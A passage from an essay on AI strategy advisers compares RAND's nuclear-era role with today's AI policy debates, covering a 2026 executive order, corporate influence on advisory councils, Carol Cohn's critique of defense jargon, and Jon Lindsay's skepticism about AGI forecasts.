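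The Trump administration became somewhat more cautious in 2026. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that officials briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. The order Trump signed on June 2 instead set up a process for companies to voluntarily share models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). The change followed rapid advances in AI hacking, which may have persuaded officials more than any adviser did.

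### Strategists inside the companies

Early RAND worked for the Air Force, which owned the bombers. Today private companies own the most advanced AI, and they employ their own researchers and policy staff. In 2025, Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep export controls on chips for national security reasons. Its argument may be right, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

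Company experts know things that RAND's do not, such as what an unreleased model can do and how it behaved in testing. A company can choose what to tell outsiders, much as General Power shut civilians out of games of his war plan. An outside adviser is most useful when a company has a reason to understate a problem, which is also when the company is least likely to share the facts.

Industry also has more direct routes to the president. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, reports in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that one of the first 13 appointees to Trump's science and technology council is a scientist. The investor David Sacks co-chairs the council.

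Sacks is also a prominent critic of the philanthropists who fund work on AI risk. Fortune (2025) reports his charge that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and wanted AI's benefits too. The poll cannot show what caused the gap. Ipsos surveys had put the American figure at about 35 percent in 2022, so Americans grew slightly more favorable during the period when, by Sacks's account, the funding was turning them against AI.

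### The language of the advisers

Other critics object to how the adviser's role changes the people who take it on. The feminist scholar Carol Cohn spent a year among American defense intellectuals in the mid-1980s and described it in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). These intellectuals called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue" strikes. Cohn enjoyed learning the language, but the better she spoke it, the harder it became to say what troubled her. The language had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability". When she used ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant.

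One of Cohn's examples concerned missiles with a single warhead each. Suppose each side has 1,000 of them and an attacker needs two to destroy one enemy missile. An attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. An article she read concluded that the aggressor would end up worse off than the victim. This baffled Cohn, because the victim's country had just suffered 1,000 nuclear explosions, until she realized that the calculation included only weapons.

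A defender could reply that the calculation shows why nobody would attack, which keeps the people alive. Kahn bluntly asked those who complained of RAND's icy rationality, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" Brodie's hydrogen bomb study supports both sides, since it turned him against strategic bombing but not against building the bomb.

Cohn's evidence comes mostly from one center and can't show that different words would have produced different policies. But it suggests that AI strategy analysts could check each result by restating it in ordinary words and seeing whether it still seems acceptable. For example, "empowered nonexpert" is a mild name for somebody starting a plague, and a payoff of −900 is easier to trade against a prize than the deaths it stands for.

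The forum post *Are you really in a race?* draws a related lesson from Ellsberg, who came to regard his part in nuclear planning as the greatest mistake of his life. It advises AI experts to make sure a race exists before joining it, to be wary when others stress secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, criticizes talk of AGI itself and compares it to religious prophecy about the end of the world. Perry World House, RAND's partner on the 2025 essays about an AGI race, published the essay. AI companies and military contractors profit from both the hopes and the fears, and he thinks the forecasts look more precise than they are. He expects the real dangers to be more ordinary, such as officials who trust automated systems too much, officers who forget how to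 think without them, or a financial crisis when investors lose faith.

Lindsay also argues that writers on AGI contradict themselves, so that anything follows from what they say. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others that predicts both order and chaos. This argument is weak, because listing possible futures is not claiming that all of them will happen. A fairer complaint would be that RAND's five-problem framework is so broad that it fits almost any event, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

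Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero", partly because he thinks machines cannot supply the judgment that war requires. But by AGI he means a single system that surpasses humans in every area, while Mitre means human-level ability across a wide variety of tasks. AGI in Mitre's sense could arrive and cause most of Mitre's five problems without meeting Lindsay's definition. Lindsay's confidence also looks harder to justify after a year in which general-purpose AI agents learned to finish day-long software tasks.

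RAND responds to such skepticism that the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm of being caught unprepared. This is true of studies and exercises, but less true of advice that leads a government to speed up its own AI programs, because a rival may do the same even if the original fear was mistaken.
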